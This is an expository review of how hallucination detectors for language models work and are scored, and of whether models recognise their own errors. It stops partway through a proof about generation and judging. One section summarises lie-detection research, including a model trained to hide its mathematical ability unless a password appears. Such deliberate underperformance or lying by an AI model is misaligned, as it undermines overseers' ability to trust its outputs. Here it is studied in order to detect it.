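# Hallucination detection in stronger language models, and the errors a model does not recognise as false

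## How hallucination detectors work and how they are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. Nothing in this process checks the text against the facts, so the model can produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely a model's statement is to be false. Most detectors do this without looking anything up.

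Researchers disagree about whether detection gets easier or harder as models improve. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were better at judging their own answers. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models made fewer errors, but that the remaining errors were harder to detect. Much of the disagreement arises because the two papers used different signals, kinds of error and measures of success.

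### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) cite a survey that counted 31 frameworks for it, and they apply the word to every kind of model error, including bias and failures of common sense. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) define it more narrowly as text that is coherent but factually wrong. They told their annotators to ignore grammar and opinions and check only facts, first against Wikipedia and then with Google.

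In an older sense, a hallucination is a departure from a source document. If a model summarises a news article and adds a detail that the article lacks, the summary is unfaithful even if the detail is true. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article is faithful but false. Checking faithfulness means comparing the summary with the article, but a detector of factual hallucinations has no such text to compare with. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that looks for names, dates and citations that are factually wrong. They do not claim that it finds contradictions of a supplied source.

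Hron and colleagues use the training data as another standard. They trained models from scratch on a database of facts and counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched nothing in that database for the question asked. Because the data contained the correct answers and no wrong ones, this standard comes close to the factual sense of hallucination for facts the models had seen.

### One question, four signals

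In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort detectors into four families by the signal each one uses. An example from Kadavath and colleagues can illustrate all four. The question is "Who was the third president of the United States?", and five answers sampled from a model are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Jefferson is correct, but the answer being tested is James Monroe.

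The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own words. For an answer s to a question x, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

p(s | x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₍<ᵢ₎, x)

If the model gave "James" a probability of 0.3 and then "Monroe" 0.8 (invented figures), the answer's probability would be their product, 0.24. Long answers look improbable merely because they involve multiplying more numbers below one, so researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead (here −0.71). Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction has worked in practice but has little theory behind it. Other versions use the probability of the least probable token, or measure how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary at each step.

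Two things make this signal less reliable. First, most tokens in a full sentence are filler, and their probabilities carry little information about the fact. Orgad and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with reference answers, using Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Averaging over all tokens scored 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while taking the minimum over only the answer tokens scored 0.75. Second, different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, as with "James Monroe" and "It was James Monroe", so a low probability may reflect the choice of phrase.

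Semantic entropy, the best-known measure of agreement between samples, deals with the wording problem. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised it and tested it more widely. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the random element of the sampling switched on.
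2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group c, and compute the entropy over the groups.

The formula is

SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the sum of p(s | x) over the answers s in group c.

Entropy is zero when one meaning has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across meanings. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the benefit of grouping answers by meaning with a question about the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings.

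Farquhar and colleagues also offer a discrete version, which counts samples and needs no token probabilities. The five presidential answers fall into four groups, with Jefferson at 2/5 and the others at 1/5 each, which gives an entropy of 1.33. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and 1.61 if they all had different meanings. Each question gets a single score, so "Thomas Jefferson" and "James Monroe" would be rated equally doubtful.

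In tests with ten samples per question and 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The step that groups answers by meaning can fail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the method, estimates that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer.

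The third family of detectors has the model judge whether an answer is true. In the version Kadavath and colleagues called P(True), they gave the model the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and used the probability the model gave to "(A)" as the score. Each answer gets its own score, so Monroe and Jefferson can score differently. In a second version, the prompt first lists the five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", which improved results considerably on short-answer tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, typical scores were near 50%. Adding examples mostly improved calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. It had less effect on how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

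Probes, the last family, bypass the output. For each token, every layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from which the next layer works. A probe is a small classifier that reads one of these vectors. The linear version is

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the weighted sum for the token "Monroe" came to 1.1, the probe would put the chance of an error at 0.75.

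To train a probe, researchers have a model answer thousands of questions with known answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the hidden states. They then adjust w and b until p is high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. They do not change the language model. Instead of using questions with known answers, Su and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles off just before a name, let the model continue, and label the result by whether the right name follows. For long free text, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model with web search, label each name, date and citation as supported or not.

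A probe's accuracy depends on which token it reads. On the Mistral trivia test, Orgad and colleagues got 0.71 from the last token the model generated and 0.85 from the last token of the answer itself (such as "Monroe" in a longer sentence). A probe on the final token of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76. A probe's score therefore partly reflects how likely the model is to get the question right, whatever it goes on to answer. Orgad and colleagues found the middle to later layers most informative. Tan and colleagues pick whichever layer does best on held-out data, Su and colleagues use the top layer, and Obeso and colleagues read at 95% of the depth. Obeso and colleagues score every token as it appears and use the highest score within a name or date as the score for the whole, since only part of it may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

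A probe can perform worse on questions unlike its training examples. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe as a baseline, and its performance dropped when the test questions came from a different dataset. Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked across tasks only when the tasks required similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

### The scope of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues, who invented semantic entropy, claim only that it detects what they call confabulations, answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, in response to identical instructions. People often cite semantic entropy more broadly, as a general hallucination detector.

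They exclude several other causes of error: wrong facts learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that a model produces because training rewarded them. Entropy is zero whenever all the samples share the same meaning, so five answers of "James Monroe" would have scored the same as five of "Jefferson". Sebastian Farquhar said in a statement that the University of Oxford (2024) published with the paper, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Tan and colleagues later used the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that have the same meaning in every sample.

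Farquhar and colleagues treat the 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations, because the test data labelled answers only as right or wrong and so included consistent errors too. The figure is also an average over whatever mix of errors those models made on those questions.

### Scoring a detector

Each of the four signals produces a number. To turn that number into a warning, a user has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags a statement. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 statements at one threshold.

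| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| True statements | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of statements that are false, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of false statements that the detector flags, 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of true statements that it flags by mistake, 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 70 out of 160, or 44%. Most flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector finds most of the errors and flags only one true statement in ten. The recall and false-positive rate are realistic, since Obeso and colleagues report about 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate for their best probes on long text. They consider that too weak for practical deployment.

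Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector. The detector in the table classifies 880 of the 1,000 statements correctly (88%), but one that flagged nothing would classify 900 correctly (90%). Hron and colleagues likewise point out that if a model hallucinates 5% of the time, a detector that flags nothing is 95% accurate.

Researchers can compare detectors fairly at one threshold each by fixing the false-positive rate and reporting the recall. In the table, recall is 0.70 at a false-positive rate of 10%. The more common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no fixed threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the share of pairs of one false and one true statement in which the false statement has the higher score, with ties counting half. The 100 false and 900 true statements here make 90,000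 such pairs. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the scores quoted above are AUROC values.

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks statements. A detector that gave every false statement a score of 0.51 and every true one 0.50 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, even though those scores would be useless as probabilities. The detector with the higher AUROC may also be worse at a given threshold. On mathematics problems answered by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, Obeso and colleagues compared a plain linear probe with one trained alongside small add-on weights inside the model, a technique called LoRA. The LoRA probe had the higher AUROC, 0.875 against 0.864, but at a 10% false-positive rate it caught 65% of the errors, while the plain probe caught 69%.

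AUC-PR is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. It suits cases where errors are rare and false alarms are harmful, but its chance level equals the base rate, which is the share of statements that are false. If 10% of the 1,000 statements are false, a detector that picks statements at random will have a precision of 10% on average, however many it picks. An AUC-PR of 0.40 is therefore far above chance when 10% of the statements are false, but below chance when 55% are.

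AUC-PR depends on the proportion of hallucinations, as the arithmetic above shows, so a drop in AUC-PR from one model to the next can come partly from the second model making fewer errors. Hron and colleagues chose AUC-PR because they had found accuracy misleading, but in a plot caption they incorrectly describe it as independent of that proportion. AUROC is independent of it, because recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, and adding more true statements of the same sort changes neither.

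The base rate of hallucination differs widely between studies. In the test set that Su and colleagues built, 30% of GPT-J-6B's sentences were false (172 of 572), as were 55% of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's (329 of 596). For the largest models that Hron and colleagues trained, the rate was about 5% on facts seen in training.

All of these measures depend on correct labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 729 of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the details they had not changed. A human annotator agreed with the system's labels on 84% of 50 samples. Errors at this rate limit the score that even an excellent detector could get, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

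### The model that writes and the model that the detector reads

A probe usually reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, because generation already produces those states and reading them takes almost no extra computation. It is also possible to feed the finished text into a second model and train a probe on that model's hidden states. The generating model is the one that wrote the text, and the reading model is the one whose hidden states the detector reads.

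Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and ran each one on text from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what a probe achieved on its own model's text. They infer that the probes respond mostly to features that the models share. Tan and colleagues combine the score s_M from a probe on the generating model with the score s_V from a probe on another model. Their detector returns (1 − λ)·s_M + λ·s_V, and they choose the weight λ on held-out data. A model other than the generator can also compute P(True), since, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, a model typically has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it generated from tokens someone else supplied.

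Any claim about stronger models depends on whether the stronger model is generating the text or reading it to detect errors. The errors that remain in a more capable generator's text may be harder to find, while a more capable reader may be better at finding them. When a probe uses the generating model's own internal activations, the same model fills both roles, so comparing a small model with a large one changes both at once.

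### What "stronger" means in these studies

Strength usually means size, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Kadavath and colleagues studied four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most later work uses open models, whose weights anyone can download. The main tests of Farquhar and colleagues use models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, those of Obeso and colleagues use models with 8 to 70 billion, and Tan and colleagues count errors in models with 1 to 72 billion. Hron and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, but in their study strength also depends on the length of training, which ranged from one pass through the data to 200.

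Other comparisons rank models by accuracy on the test questions. Within one family, larger models tend to be more accurate, as they were for Kadavath and colleagues. But a larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one from another family. In the sentences that Su and colleagues collected, the 13-billion-parameter chat model was wrong far more often than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, although the chat and base models received different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

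Researchers rely on open models of up to about 70 billion parameters because a probe needs hidden states, and people outside the companies seldom have access to those of the leading commercial systems. When Farquhar and colleagues wanted to include GPT-4, they could see neither its hidden states nor its output probabilities, so they had to drop the hidden-state baseline and count samples instead of using probabilities.

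## What it means for a model to recognise its own error

A detector that uses only signals from the model that wrote a text can work only if those signals differ between the model's false statements and its true ones. Researchers often describe this difference by saying the model "knows" or "recognises" that it is wrong. They test for it in at least four ways, and the same false answer can pass one test and fail another. Calling an error recognised or unrecognised therefore makes sense only in relation to a named test.

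### Four tests on one false answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to name the national animal of Greenland. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model gave the reference answer, polar bear, six times out of six. When the prompt had only one worked example and an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

The table shows that answer's result on each of the four tests. Only the rewording result comes from the study. The other three are hypothetical, included to show how the tests can give different results.

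| Test | Procedure | Result for "Arctic fox" | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | In a new session, ask the model whether the Arctic fox is Greenland's national animal | "Yes" (invented) | No |
| Resampling | Run the same prompt ten more times with random sampling | "Arctic fox" every time (invented) | No |
| Rewording | Drop the instruction about accuracy and ask again | "Polar bear" (reported) | Yes |
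| Hidden state | Apply a probe, trained on other answers, to the hidden state at "fox" | 0.8 probability of error (invented) | Yes |

The asking test covers both P(True) and a plain yes or no. Semantic entropy is the usual measure for resampling, and the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent are by definition unrecognised under this test. Rewording can mean paraphrasing the question or changing the instructions around it, as long as the new prompt adds no information about the answer.

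The tests also differ in whether they need the correct answer. Asking and resampling work without it, so either can serve directly as a detector. The rewording test needs it, because otherwise a researcher cannot tell which wording produced the error. That makes it a tool for sorting errors after the fact. A probe needs correct answers for its training examples but not for the statement being tested.

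### Models that reject their own claims

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) applied the asking test to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The correct answer to every question in the second and third sets was no.

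Zhang and colleagues chose these questions because, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model cannot solve large instances of the prime and flight problems within the computation for a single token. Both models still answered yes or no in the first token more than 95% of the time. When that token was wrong, the models always justified it in the text that followed. Asked whether 9677 was prime, GPT-4 said no and gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation, although the product is 9685. The researchers then asked the same model about each of these false claims in a new session, where GPT-4 correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

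ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims in this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations because each one keeps the model's answer consistent with an earlier mistake.

GPT-4 rejected a larger share of its errors than ChatGPT did, but it also made more of them, answering only 16.6% of the questions correctly against ChatGPT's 39.87%. Multiplying each model's average error rate by the average share of errors it failed to reject suggests that ChatGPT made errors and failed to reject them on roughly 20% of all questions, and GPT-4 on roughly 11%.

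This comparison is dated, and even in 2023 it was weak evidence about model strength. It covers only two models, and OpenAI has not published their sizes. The questions were hard to answer immediately, but the false justifications were easy to check, since testing one division is simpler than testing whether a number is prime. The researchers also ran the check only on wrong answers, where rejection was always the right response, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised both rates.

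The same experiment shows that the tests can give different results on real data. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the errors about senators disappeared, and error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Most of the original errors therefore count as recognised under the rewording test as well as the asking test. Resampling would have found fewer of them, because error rates stayed about as high as before at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, settings that make sampling more random. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer to more than 80% of the questions, so most repeated samples must have given the same wrong yes or no, even if the factors or flights offered in support varied.

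### Snowballing in later models

The closest later studies change this design rather than repeat it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the correct result. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

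A value of 0 means that the model recovers equally well whether the error appears to come from the user or from the model itself, and a value of 1 means that it recovers only when the error appears to come from the user. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its turn without comment when its own reply contained "The answer is 3".

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and small or even negative for reasoning models. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary fine-tuning sets, which contain almost no answers with a correction partway through. Tsui also offers the blind spot as an explanation of snowballing.

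Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model sizes, but it was smaller in the larger of two Llama models. On the three test sets, it was 83%, 97% and 89% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 46%, 69% and 32% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The models also differ in version, so the gap may not be due to size alone.

A model may never have made a planted error itself. Tsui also tested errors that models had made on their own, in mathematics and in factual tasks, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when the errors appeared in a user's message. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. These rates are far below the 67% and 87% of 2023, probably because both the errors and the question differed. Zhang and colleagues had picked errors that were easy to check, and they asked directly about a single isolated claim. A recognition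 rate from the asking test therefore means little without the wording of the question.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined snowballing, where one unsupported claim makes another more likely, in long answers from open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster, which is true of the ratio, but larger models made fewer errors in both situations. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying these figures by the ratios shows that the chance after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 0.80 to about 0.50.

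Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy but did not ask the models about their claims in isolation. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on errors that directly followed another error than on the first error in the run. A resampling test with a threshold set to catch the first error will therefore tend to miss the errors that follow from it.

*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on prompts containing false premises. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average than with true context, and GPT-5.2's fell by 16.9 points. The loss grew with model size in several model families, although larger models also corrected the premise more often. Because the researchers wrote the premises, the results are only indirect evidence of how a model treats its own false claims.

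### Knowledge and certainty

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues sort model errors into four categories, based on whether the model has the correct answer stored in its parameters and how certain it is of the wrong answer it gave.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge present | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Knowledge absent | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Of the four tests, rewording is close to the knowledge axis, while resampling and the probability of the model's own words fall under the certainty axis. These tests disagree in the certainty misalignment cell, where the model produces the correct answer under another prompt but gives the wrong one with high certainty.

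Simhi and colleagues tested what Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B knew by having each model answer every question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times with mild random sampling. They counted a question as known if all six answers exactly matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did, and set aside the 3% to 5% of questions in between. About two thirds of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset counted as known, and about a third of those in the Natural Questions dataset.

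They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts told the model to be truthful, some were written as if by a hesitant user, and some read like ordinary requests. One, full of spelling mistakes, described a test with a pass mark of 50%. The models now answered between 3% and 14% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the prompt, model and dataset. "Arctic fox" was one of these wrong answers. The group had developed the method a year earlier in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), where they sampled five answers to each question and counted it as known if at least four were correct.

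Six correct answers might still be a poor measure of knowledge, so the *HACK* study checks it by steering, which means changing a model's hidden states while it answers. If the correct answer is stored in the model, the right change should sometimes bring it out, even though steering supplies no facts. The formula is

E′ = E + α(F − H)

where E is a hidden state, F the average over correct answers, H the average over wrong ones, and α a constant that sets the strength. The researchers applied it to the 48 attention heads (small components within the layers) that best separated correct answers from wrong ones.

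On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the model had the relevant knowledge and under 8% where it did not. Simhi and colleagues report a maximum of 22%. The gap held for every model and type of prompt, which suggests that the two groups of errors really do differ. Individual labels could still be wrong, since steering left roughly four in five of the "known" errors uncorrected.

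They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. They set each threshold where it best separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge had certainty above the threshold. This range covers only errors made despite knowledge, not all errors. With prompts that resembled ordinary requests, models made such errors on about 4% to 11% of known questions, so high-certainty errors affected between 0.3% and 5% of the questions a model could answer.

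These errors are uncommon, but they recur. On Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors found with different sets of prompts overlapped several times as much as random samples of errors did. Simhi and colleagues also compared methods for making a model abstain when it is about to be wrong. On high-certainty errors, prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer did worst, measures of certainty did somewhat better, and probes did best. Probes did nearly as well on these errors as on others. Similarly, in the "Arctic fox" table, asking the model and resampling its answer both miss an error that the hidden state reveals.

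*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, reported high-certainty errors despite knowledge under two prompts, one in the voice of a child and the other the misspelled test scenario. Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge exceeded the certainty threshold. In the one larger model tested, Gemma-2-27B, certainty in errors was about the same as in Gemma-2-9B or slightly higher. Simhi and colleagues suggest that the problem may grow with model size, but a single pair of models with a threefold difference in parameters shows little more than that the problem persisted in the larger one.

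The same paper reports that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, are more confident when wrong. About 20% of base Mistral's errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had 0.9 or higher. A detector that flags answers below a fixed probability would therefore need a higher threshold for the tuned model. But if the tuned model is also more confident in its correct answers, the ranking of true and false answers, and therefore the AUROC, may hardly change.

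Both papers focus on errors a model makes despite knowing the correct answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* explicitly excludes cases where the model does not know the correct answer and is certain of a wrong one. The model fails to recognise such an uninformed guess as false under both resampling and rewording.

### Errors that survive rewording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify a model's wrong answers by how it responds when the question is reworded. They ask each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If any combination yields the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation". If the model never answers correctly but says something like "I don't know" at least once, they label the case as expressed uncertainty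 and do not count it as a hallucination.

The second term can be confusing because Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for answers that change with the random seed, which is close to the opposite. Yarin Gal co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced semantic entropy.

About ten paraphrases were enough to give stable labels. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, some rewording fixed 62% of the wrong answers, 36% persisted, and 2% counted as expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So the model would admit doubt about most of the errors that no rewording could fix, if given the chance. This is a generous standard, though, because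 a single admission among many attempts counts as expressed uncertainty.

The rule for correct answers is also generous. On the typical question that rewording could fix, Gemma was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. *HACK* requires six correct answers out of six. A model that is right on 15% of independent attempts would get all six wrong 38% of the time and almost never get all six right. Simhi and colleagues would mostly classify such a question as unknown or leave it out, while Kim and colleagues would call the knowledge accessible. Kim and colleagues also point out that the share of persistent errors is an upper bound, because testing another paraphrase can only move errors out of that group.

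They also ran existing detectors on each class of error. When the model was not invited to admit doubt, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of persistent errors and 36% of the others. When it was invited to, they missed half of the few persistent errors that remained. Results varied widely between detectors, and a miss rate does not measure false alarms. Signals from hidden states did better on persistent errors than on errors that rewording corrected, while signals in the wording of the answer did worst on the persistent ones. An error can thus fail the rewording test completely and still be detectable from the hidden state. Associated hallucinations, wrong answers driven by a strong learned association with the subject, may be an exception.

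### Errors and lies

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, defines a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. An error that the model does not recognise is therefore not a lie. If a model wrongly says "Arctic fox" but gives every sign of treating it as true, the statement is false but honest.

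This is why research on lie detection has to establish first that the model has the correct information. If a researcher skipped this check and labelled every false statement a lie, some of those statements would actually be mistakes. A lie detector that correctly didn't flag the mistakes would be marked wrong, and one that responded only to difficult questions might score well.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the prompt was neutral and incorrectly when it implied that the user meant harm. This rewording test resembles the way *HACK* isolates errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, but the pressure in the lie experiment differs because it gives the model a reason to withhold the right answer.

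In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to do mathematics well only when a password appeared in the prompt. It is hard to tell whether its wrong answers without the password are lies, because the model might take them for correct in that context. The researchers add that its beliefs may depend so much on context that the word "belief" no longer applies. They quoted the solutions back to the model without the password and asked whether the solutions contained false statements. The model's answers separated correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. When they had the model write the user's next message, it conceded the error in 77% of wrong solutions, but it also claimed an error in 40% of correct ones. They call the evidence significant but not definitive.

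Wang and colleagues' definition of a lie does not clearly separate lying from snowballing. A model may be "confused" in the moment and produce a statement that it would call false in most other contexts, and the definition still counts that as a lie. GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 could therefore count as a lie, although nothing suggests deceit.

Asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82 across five such settings. This figure doesn't measure how well the method detects hallucinations in general, because the researchers chose settings with evidence that the model knew its false statements were false.

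### Whether "recognise" claims too much

None of these experiments shows that a model has anything like a person's awareness of being wrong. The tests do not depend on such awareness, because each can be stated without the words "recognise" or "believe". The asking test checks whether the model assigns a high probability to "no" when a prompt asks if the statement is true. Resampling checks whether its answers to a repeated prompt differ in meaning, and rewording checks whether some equivalent prompt produces the reference answer. The hidden-state test checks whether a classifier trained on labelled examples places the statement among the false ones. Kim and colleagues treat "knowledge" in the same way. They count it as accessible if some equivalent prompt elicits it, but say that nobody can verify from outside whether a model truly possesses it.

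The objection still has some force when the tests disagree. A person who says "Arctic fox" and later "polar bear" presumably had some opinion at the time, and one could ask what it was. For a model, there may be no fact about its opinion beyond the four results, so it would be a mistake to treat any one test as the measure of what the model "really" believes.

This objection is strongest against the hidden-state test. A probe shows that the activations contain information correlated with error, but not that the model uses this information when choosing its words. The information may not even concern the statement, since Orgad and colleagues could partly predict errors from the question alone, before the model had given an answer it could recognise as false.

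## Why detection could get easier or harder as models improve

A more capable model has stored more correct facts, so a false statement is more likely to conflict with one of them. That should make the statement easier to detect. But the model also makes fewer such errors, so the ones that remain may be those it treats as true. Both effects can occur at once, because the first applies to false statements in general and the second only to the errors the model still makes. Detection scores can also fall for purely arithmetical reasons, even if no individual error has become harder to detect.

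### The case for easier detection

The case rests on three premises:

1. A more capable model has stored more correct facts.
2. A statement that conflicts with a stored fact leaves a trace in the model's hidden states or output that a detector can read.
3. The false statements under test conflict with facts the model has stored.

The claim about stored facts is the least disputed, and it fits Hron and colleagues' finding that larger models made fewer errors on facts in their training data.

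A possible mechanism for the trace comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer language model on strings made of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that registers whether the first pair is true can therefore predict the second attribute better. When there are many possible attributes, the gain per string approaches

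H(ρ) = − ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits, which is 1 bit if half the strings are true and 0.08 if 99% are.

The trace arises by cancellation. When the model reads the subject, it adds the stored attribute to its hidden state, and when it reads the attribute that follows, it subtracts that attribute. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector than if they differ. The layer then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. In a version with 99% true strings, the model memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches of training, but the linear signal appeared only after about 7,500.

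The evidence from full-sized models is less conclusive. Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Between training steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%, and the AUROC of a linear probe that predicted whether the preceding statements in the prompt were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. They found no evidence that rescaling produced the signal in this model. Results from a single model during training also cannot show that a larger model would have a clearer signal.

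The mechanism requires false statements to occur near other false statements in the training text. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues report that events labelled "certain-false" appeared together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But the label marks events that the article presents as not having happened. The resignation in "The minister did not resign" would get this label even if the sentence were true, so the figure is little evidence of whether false statements cluster.

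The argument's weakest premise is that false statements conflict with what the model has stored. In the one-layer model, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data. A memorised falsehood would cancel just as a fact does, and a subject with no stored attribute would leave nothing to cancel. The researchers created their false statements by swapping in other attributes. On such statements, a linear classifier applied to Llama-3-8B was more than 95% accurate in the middle and last layers. A model's own errors are not random swaps, and some match what it has stored. The argument therefore applies much better to a strong model reading someone else's text than to one reading its own.

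### Does a better writer have to be a better judge?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove an inequality that seems to help the case for easier detection. They divide the plausible answers to a question into valid answers and errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. They then define a judging test, called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid answers drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model acts as judge by accepting any answer to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

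generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

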